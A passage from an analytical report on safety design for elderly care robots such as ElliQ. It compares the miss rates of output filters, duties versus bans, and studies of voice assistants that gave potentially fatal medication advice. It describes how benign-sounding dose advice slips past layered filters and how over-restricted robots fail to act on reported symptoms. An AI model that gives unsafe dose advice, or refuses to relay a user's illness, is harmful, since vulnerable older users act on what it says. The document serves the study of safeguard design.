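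| Step | Learned or fixed | How it could let dose advice through |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing script or generated talk | probably learned, at least in part | by treating a question about pills as small talk |
| Suppliers' filters | learned | by passing a friendly remark that breaks no general rule |
| The maker's ethics model | presumably learned | by missing an unusual wording |
| Scripted replacement text | fixed | only if someone wrote dose advice into it |
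| Hard-coded rules | fixed | by having no rule for that sentence |

The scripted text is the most dependable part because people have approved its words. But the robot uses it only after the ethics model detects a problem, so if the model misses the problem, the approved text never plays. The hard-coded rules always catch the patterns they contain, but they are reportedly meant to protect ElliQ's character, not to catch advice about doses. Even for protecting its character, they can only check the form of a sentence, so a rule that blocks "I am human" could still allow "When I was a girl, we had no television", which also implies that ElliQ is human.

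The ethics model also has to distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable mentions of medicine. Berlinger and colleagues explain that if a user connects ElliQ to health professionals, they can set medication instructions for it. The model therefore has to allow "It's time for your blood pressure pill" but block "You could skip your blood pressure pill."

In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, Skuler says that ElliQ has "built-in guardrails" so that it "doesn't say anything inappropriate". If the guardrail is a learned model, this can only describe an aim or a low failure rate. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* state that the services are not medical or health-related advice. This disclaimer may matter in court, but it doesn't affect what the language model generates.

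### How much filters miss

The maker's published descriptions of ElliQ's filters give no error rates, but researchers have measured other filters on similar material. For *GRANDGUARD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected questions that are riskier for older people than for younger ones, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. Five existing filters caught between 5.7% (OpenAI's moderation service) and 38.0% of them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 35.6%.

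Those figures depend partly on how Fan and colleagues define an unsafe question. They count a question as unsafe if it comes from an older person and matches one of 50 types of risk without any precaution, and the filters' developers had never trained them on that standard. Filters do much better on openly dangerous questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that a small version of Llama Guard 3 caught 98.6% of 1,100 high-risk medical queries, though it also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical ones. OpenAI's service blocked only 0.2% of the harmless queries but caught just 46.0% of the dangerous ones. The paper recommends such filters as one layer of defence, not as a substitute for understanding medical risk.

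Training makes the filter much more accurate. After Fan and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 on their own examples, it classified 96.2% of questions and 93.2% of replies correctly. Accuracy would probably be lower in real conversations, because a language model generated most of the questions from 500 that the researchers wrote, and people at home don't talk in the same patterns.

The study also supports having a separate check. When Fan and colleagues asked language models directly whether a question was risky for an older person, the models recognised up to 95% of the risky ones, yet many answered the same questions unsafely. Adding a risk analysis to the prompt raised the share of safe replies from 39.6% to 91.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 89.8% to 94.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may need less help. A reply also counted as unsafe if it merely failed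 to mention the risk, so the remaining failures weren't all dangerous advice.

Newer filters are more specialised. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) presents one for medical text, trained using a general "teacher" model and six expert models. Its developers want a filter that can find the harmful sentence within a longer piece of advice, which could let a robot drop that sentence instead of the whole reply. Because the filter is a trained model, it can still miss harmful content.

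Better training can't remove every error, because no algorithm can determine what every text means. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows this for texts that describe programs. For a care robot's short replies, ordinary misses matter far more.

Suppose a robot's language model gives dose advice in 1 contact out of 10,000, as in the earlier example, which meant an 81% chance of at least one such reply in a year. Add a filter that misses 6.8% of bad replies, the error rate of Fan and colleagues' trained filter if it errs equally often on safe and unsafe replies. The yearly chance falls to

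1 − (1 − 0.0001 × 0.068)^16,425 ≈ 0.11.

A second and third filter of the same quality would reduce the yearly chance from 11% to about 0.05% if the three erred independently, but they probably wouldn't. "Half should be fine today" is short, kind and free of medical terms, so if it gets past one filter, it has a good chance of getting past the others. In the worst case, all three miss the same sentences and the yearly chance stays at 11%. How differently the layers work therefore matters more than how many there are. An exact list of blocked phrases adds more protection to a learned filter than a second learned filter with similar training would, at least for the phrases on the list.

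The same filter would also block some harmless replies. If it wrongly blocked 6.8% of them, a robot with 45 contacts a day would replace about three harmless replies a day with its scripted text.

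## What a tightly restricted robot fails to do

Engineers add masks, grammars and filters to stop a robot from doing harm, but these restrictions can also harm an older person by stopping the robot from helping. For example, a filter that replaces three harmless replies a day is a small nuisance unless one of them was "Shall I call your nurse?"

### Never and eventually

Computer scientists call a statement that something will not happen a safety property, and a statement that something must happen a liveness property. Lamport (1977) used these terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, which deals with programs that run side by side. In the paper's first example, one program puts messages into a buffer, a store with limited room, and another takes them out. The requirement that the first program never adds a message to a full buffer is a safety property. A requirement that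 every message eventually comes out would be a liveness property.

Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do, and liveness as what it must eventually do. An ontology with an admissible set specifies what a robot is allowed to do, so the robot can have every safety property, in this technical sense, that its designers asked for and still fail to help someone lying on the floor.

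Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the two ideas exact. They treat a run of a program as a sequence of states. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can put it right. Once the robot has said "Half should be fine", no later sentence can unsay it. A rule is a liveness property if no finite stretch of a run can break it beyond repair, because the required event could still come later. One example is a "leads-to" rule, under which every event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. The duty to call a nurse has this form:

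G (reportsChestPain ⇒ F nurseCalled)

A robot that does nothing satisfies every ban on its own acts and words, including a ban on giving dose advice. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a mechanism that watches a program and only blocks its steps can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something must never happen. Making such a mechanism stricter never breaks a safety property, even if it ends up blocking everything, an extreme Schneider uses to illustrate what can go wrong. A filter that only blocks speech therefore can't make a robot call a nurse.

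The definitions also explain why missed duties are hard to find. An engineer can search the log for a forbidden sentence and see exactly when the robot said it. But if the robot hasn't called the nurse an hour, or even a year, after a report of chest pain, the log doesn't yet violate the formula above, because the call could still come.

With a deadline, a robot can no longer comply with its rules by doing nothing. Schneider points out that a maximum waiting time turns a demand for service into a safety property. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, likewise observes that a response within a set time has many characteristics of safety. If the robot must call within 30 seconds and has not done so, the log shows a violation as soon as the time is up.

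A mechanism that can only block actions can't enforce a deadline, because it can't stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A robot can only observe the passing of time and what its user says.

To meet the deadline, some part of the robot has to act. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that monitors that can insert actions can enforce every safety property that blocking can, and some liveness properties. In a care robot, the inserted action could be a few lines of ordinary code that call the nurse as soon as the record shows chest pain, whatever the language model is doing. A mask that forbids every act except CallNurse also guarantees the call, but only if the robot must choose an act immediately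 and cannot wait.

### Chest pain the robot hasn't recognised

The designers want the robot to make the call whenever the woman reports chest pain but, as with reminders, the code can only check the robot's record. If the speech recogniser turns "my chest hurts" into "my guest hurts", or the model classifies "it's like an elephant sitting on me" as a joke, the record shows no chest pain and the code, working as written, does not make the call.

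Designers can make a ban unconditional, but an unconditional duty to call the nurse would require the robot to call after every sentence. Even at one call per contact, 20 robots in a care home with 45 contacts each a day would make 900 calls a day, and the nurse would soon stop responding to them.

Some duties have triggers that a robot can detect without understanding anything. Ordinary code can make it call for help when someone presses a button, or call a daughter if her mother has not touched the robot by ten in the morning. The second rule would cover a mother who is unconscious, though perhaps hours too late. In both cases, the code can guarantee only that the robot tries to call, because the network may be down or the daughter may be in a meeting.

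When a user reports something in her own words, the outcome depends on whether the robot understands her. Language models have made that much more likely.

### The Paris day hospital

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of ARI, a wheeled humanoid robot, at a geriatric day hospital in Paris. Between May and December 2023, 28 people with an average age of 78 each had one session with the robot. They could ask it freely about directions, their appointments or entertainment.

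Ten of them met the first version, which relied mostly on rules and stored answers, with some basic free generation. The other 18 met a version built around Vicuna-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model that the project ran on its own servers. Two researchers watched the recordings and classified what the robot did in each exchange. An exchange could contain more than one type of error.

| Result | Mostly rules (36 exchanges) | Language model (94 exchanges) |
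|---|---|---|
| The user got a relevant answer | 25.0% | 74.5% |
| No error of any type | 27.8% | 70.2% |
| Comprehension failure | 47.2% | 17.0% |
| Inappropriate reply | 36.1% | 14.9% |
| Reply cut off partway | 0% | 14.9% |
| Technical fault | 11.1% | 11.7% |

Inappropriate replies fell by more than half with the freer system. Blavette and colleagues count a reply as inappropriate if it is unrelated, incoherent or socially unsuitable, such as giving the hospital's opening hours when someone asks when their appointment is. The figures therefore measure how often the robot's replies didn't fit the conversation, and provide almost no evidence about dangerous advice. The first version could also generate some text, so it is unclear how many of its inappropriate replies came from stored answers.

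The language model introduced a new fault. In about one exchange in seven, the robot stopped partway through its reply. When asked where the toilets were, for example, it said they were "on your left as you come out of". An incomplete reply is a nuisance when someone needs directions to the toilet, and could be more serious in a warning about medicine.

Repeating a question often didn't help. With the first version, 47.2% of exchanges had at least one comprehension failure, and the average across all exchanges was 2.03. Exchanges with any failures therefore averaged about four, and the figure for the second version is only slightly lower. If a robot misses a first report of chest pain, designers can't count on it to understand the next one.

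People also tended to blame themselves. One participant asked, "Am I speaking loud enough?" Others wondered whether they spoke fast enough or whether their mask was the problem. They were in a quiet room and could ask the researcher beside them for help. Someone alone at home with chest pain might conclude that she had explained it badly and give up.

The improvement is large, but it is unclear from the study how much of it came from the language model. Different people used the two versions, and they may have asked different questions. The team had also refined the on-screen transcript and made the robot's vision software more efficient. Blavette and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend having the same people try both versions. The second group scored somewhat lower on a test of cognitive function, so it is unlikely that they were simply easier to understand.

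The statistical tests treat exchanges as independent, although each person contributed about four or five of them. One participant with an unclear voice could noticeably shift the percentages. The team also excluded 13 of the 41 people it recruited, some because the robot malfunctioned during their session, so both versions may have worked less well than the table indicates. Even so, a rise from 25% to 74.5% is too big to dismiss, and Vicuna is weak by current standards.

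### Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in 2018

A system that understands questions better can still give answers that are unsafe to act on. The best-known evidence comes from an older generation of voice assistants, which failed far more often than current ones would. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 adults in a laboratory written problems about medicines and emergencies. In one problem, someone who takes OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, wants to know how many drinks they can have at a party.

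Participants questioned Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words, for up to five minutes per problem, and then reported what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that could result from each action. Of 394 attempts, 168 ended with a reported action. The raters judged 49 of those actions (29%) potentially harmful, including 27 that could have been fatal.

| Assistant | No action to take | Harmless action | Potentially harmful action | Of these, potentially fatal |
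|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 125 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Google Assistant | 72 | 37 | 20 | 7 |
| Siri | 29 | 73 | 27 | 18 |

Alexa led to by far the fewest potentially harmful actions, mainly because 92% of attempts with it produced nothing to act on. Of the 11 actions people did take based on Alexa's answers, 2 were potentially harmful, compared with 27 of 100 for Siri. Eleven actions are too few to tell whether Alexa's answers were any better.

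The harm ratings also leave out omissions. In 73 of the 125 emergency attempts, participants ended up with no action to take, and the study counts these as failed tasks with no harm. In a real emergency, most people would presumably phone for help anyway. But an assistant that never answered would get a perfect harm score, so the ratings favour assistants that stay silent.

Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail. They held the assistant alone responsible in 13, the user alone in 20 and both in 11. In nine cases, the most common pattern, the user left out something important, such as another medicine, and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. One person wanted to know whether ginseng was safe with Coumadin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Alexa defined ginseng, then Coumadin, and had no answer to a third question. No filter would have stopped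 either definition, yet the person concluded after the exchange, "I think it's safe to take."

In another case, a participant tried to find out what to do for an elderly man who had clutched his chest and fallen down. Siri garbled the description and returned a useless web search, so the participant simplified the question to what to do "if a guy falls down", leaving out that the man had clutched his chest. After reading some web pages, the participant decided to keep the man still and press on any bleeding.

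A study participant taking OxyContin asked Siri how many alcoholic drinks they could have. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, with "chronic back pain" in its name, and the participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until ten. The raters judged that the misunderstanding could have been fatal, even though setting an alarm would be on almost any list of permitted actions.

Bickmore and colleagues recommend that assistants for patients either confirm what the user has said or restrict users to a menu of choices. With a menu, designers can check every path in advance, and users can see what the system can handle. But a companion robot's menu only works for problems somebody has listed, and a woman who feels strange and can't say why may not find her problem on it.

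### Disclaimers and repeated questions

Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, tested two simpler protections with 32 adults. Each participant read four questions about medicines aloud to what seemed to be four voice assistants but were recordings played by a researcher. All four assistants gave advice from the earlier study that clinicians had judged harmful. Before the advice, the assistant repeated the question either correctly or in a garbled form based on Siri's real mistakes. Half the time, it added that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

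In 54 of the 128 trials (42%), participants said they would follow the harmful advice. They did so in 33 of the 64 trials with a correct repetition and in 21 of the 64 with a garbled one. Hearing that the assistant has misunderstood apparently makes some people less willing to follow its advice. The evidence is weak, since the reported test value would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, but the interviews support the same conclusion. They also show that a correct repetition had the unwelcome side effect of making people more confident in a wrong answer.

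The disclaimer had a clearer effect. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with a disclaimer and in 4 of the 64 without one. In the other 45 trials with a disclaimer, they chose something else. Some participants found the disclaimer reassuring, while others thought it was there to protect the company. Several expected to stop listening to it if they heard it every time.

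A robot's software can guarantee that a recorded disclaimer plays after every answer from a health function, but not that anyone phones a doctor. Bickmore and colleagues also write that neither technique guarantees safety, because an assistant may understand the question perfectly and still give bad advice. The participants averaged 42 years old and most had a good grasp of medical vocabulary, yet they accepted two harmful recommendations out of five. These results are a good reason to worry about even rare bad answers from a robot that answers freely.

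### The ElliQ user with sepsis

Dor Skuler, the head of ElliQ's maker, told AARP that the robot "can save lives" and gave an example of what a less restricted robot can do. One user told ElliQ repeatedly that she wasn't feeling well. The robot asked whether it could tell her contact person, and the user went to an emergency department. Doctors treated her for a urinary tract infection that had become sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

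This is one story from the company that sells the robot, without a date or any comment from the woman or her doctors. She might have phoned somebody even without the robot. Nobody has published how many users said they felt ill and were not asked such a question, or how many went to hospital unnecessarily. Still, the story shows a plausible way for a robot to help, because people may mention a complaint to a device in the living room long before they would bother a doctor.

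The effect of a ban on health talk would have depended on what it covered. A ban on diagnosis would have changed nothing, nor would a ban on dose advice, since the robot didn't give any. But if cautious designers had forbidden the topic of illness and told the robot to change the subject whenever it came up, the robot would have responded to the woman saying she felt unwell by offering to play music. If she had tried again the next day, it might have started a quiz. Anyone checking the log would have found that the robot followed every rule, even though the infection was spreading.

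ElliQ's maker uses filters to intercept medical advice, but Oitzman and Demaitre report that the robot also tracks changes in sleep, mood and daily activity and can alert family members and clinicians, without diagnosing anything. This seems the right limit, although a filter can still let medical advice through or block something the robot should say. If it mistakes "Shall I tell your daughter you're feeling ill?" for medical advice, the robot can't ask the question that mattered most in Skuler's story.

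The robot also asks permission first. Skuler told AARP that it "doesn't do anything without a user's permission", and ElliQ's website states that the robot is not an emergency device and that users should call 911 instead. Asking permission respects the user's wishes and avoids alarming a family over a headache. But it works like an allowlist, so the robot calls no one if the user doesn't answer. Sepsis often causes confusion in older people, so a user who urgently needs the call may be unable to agree to it. A designer could ask the user, while she is well, for permission to contact her daughter if she complains of feeling ill and then doesn't respond.

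### Strict exclusion or flexibility

The main reason to exclude some behaviour strictly is that people act on what voice assistants tell them. If participants in an experiment say they would follow 42% of harmful recommendations from an unfamiliar voice, a lonely person may well follow more from a robot she thinks of as a friend. Bad decisions would then be nearly as common as bad advice, even if both were rare.

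Exclusions are also easier to combine than duties. Schneider shows that several blocking mechanisms running together satisfy all their rules, so a nurse can ban dose advice and a lawyer can ban financial advice without studying each other's rules. Duties lack this guarantee because, as Alpern and Schneider prove, two liveness properties can each be achievable and still be impossible to satisfy together. For example, a robot can satisfy "sooner or later, stop reminding her for good" or "always remind her again sooner or later", but not both. Bans can also interfere with duties, as a ban on discussing illness would have done for the ElliQ user.

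A robot that fails to help can leave the user worse off than if she had no robot, because she may have come to rely on it or her family may visit less because it is there. A maker who advertises peace of mind can hardly claim that the robot's silence does no harm. Defenders of strict exclusion can argue that bad advice makes the user worse off while a failure to help does not, but this is convincing only as long as she would still phone someone for help.

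The argument for flexibility is that restricted systems don't understand some users. A program that reacts only to keywords never sent for help when users said they felt dizzy. The first version of the Paris robot failed to give a relevant answer three times out of four. Such failures rarely lead to complaints, because users may think they spoke unclearly and the log contains no forbidden sentence.

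A rough calculation suggests that neither side wins automatically. Take the earlier robot whose language model would give dose advice in 1 contact out of 10,000, with a filter that misses 6.8% of it. On average, this robot gives dose advice about 0.11 times a year. Now suppose its user reports a serious symptom once every two years. Suppose also that a restricted robot misses 47% of such reports and a flexible one 17%, as the two Paris versions did with ordinary questions. The restricted robot then misses

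0.5 × (0.47 − 0.17) = 0.15

more reports a year. The assumptions are crude, and reports of chest pain may be easier or harder to understand than questions about toilets. But the two numbers are close enough that the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For a woman on a risky heart drug with a nurse down the corridor, strict exclusion looks better. For someone on mild medication who lives alone, missed reports are probably the greater danger.

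A robot benefits from flexibility mainly when it is listening, so designers can keep most of that benefit while restricting what it says, where strictness helps most. In Skuler's story, the robot had to notice that a woman kept saying she was unwell, ask her one question and send one message. Only the first task requires a learned model. A nurse could have approved the question in advance, and ordinary code could have sent the message. With this design, a better language model would catch more complaints without giving the robot any new way to offer advice about them.

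Bickmore and colleagues (2021) advise against unrestricted spoken input in any system designed to give medical advice, since a misheard question can lead to a dangerous answer. This objection to free listening is much weaker if the robot has no medical answers to give. Mishearing a sentence can then lead the robot to call the nurse unnecessarily, which is annoying for the nurse, or to miss a needed call, which a more restricted robot would probably have missed as well.

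The older people in the Swedish workshops wanted a robot that could help them understand what their doctor had told them. The tightly restricted robot would process their question correctly, but it would only offer to call the nurse instead of explaining.
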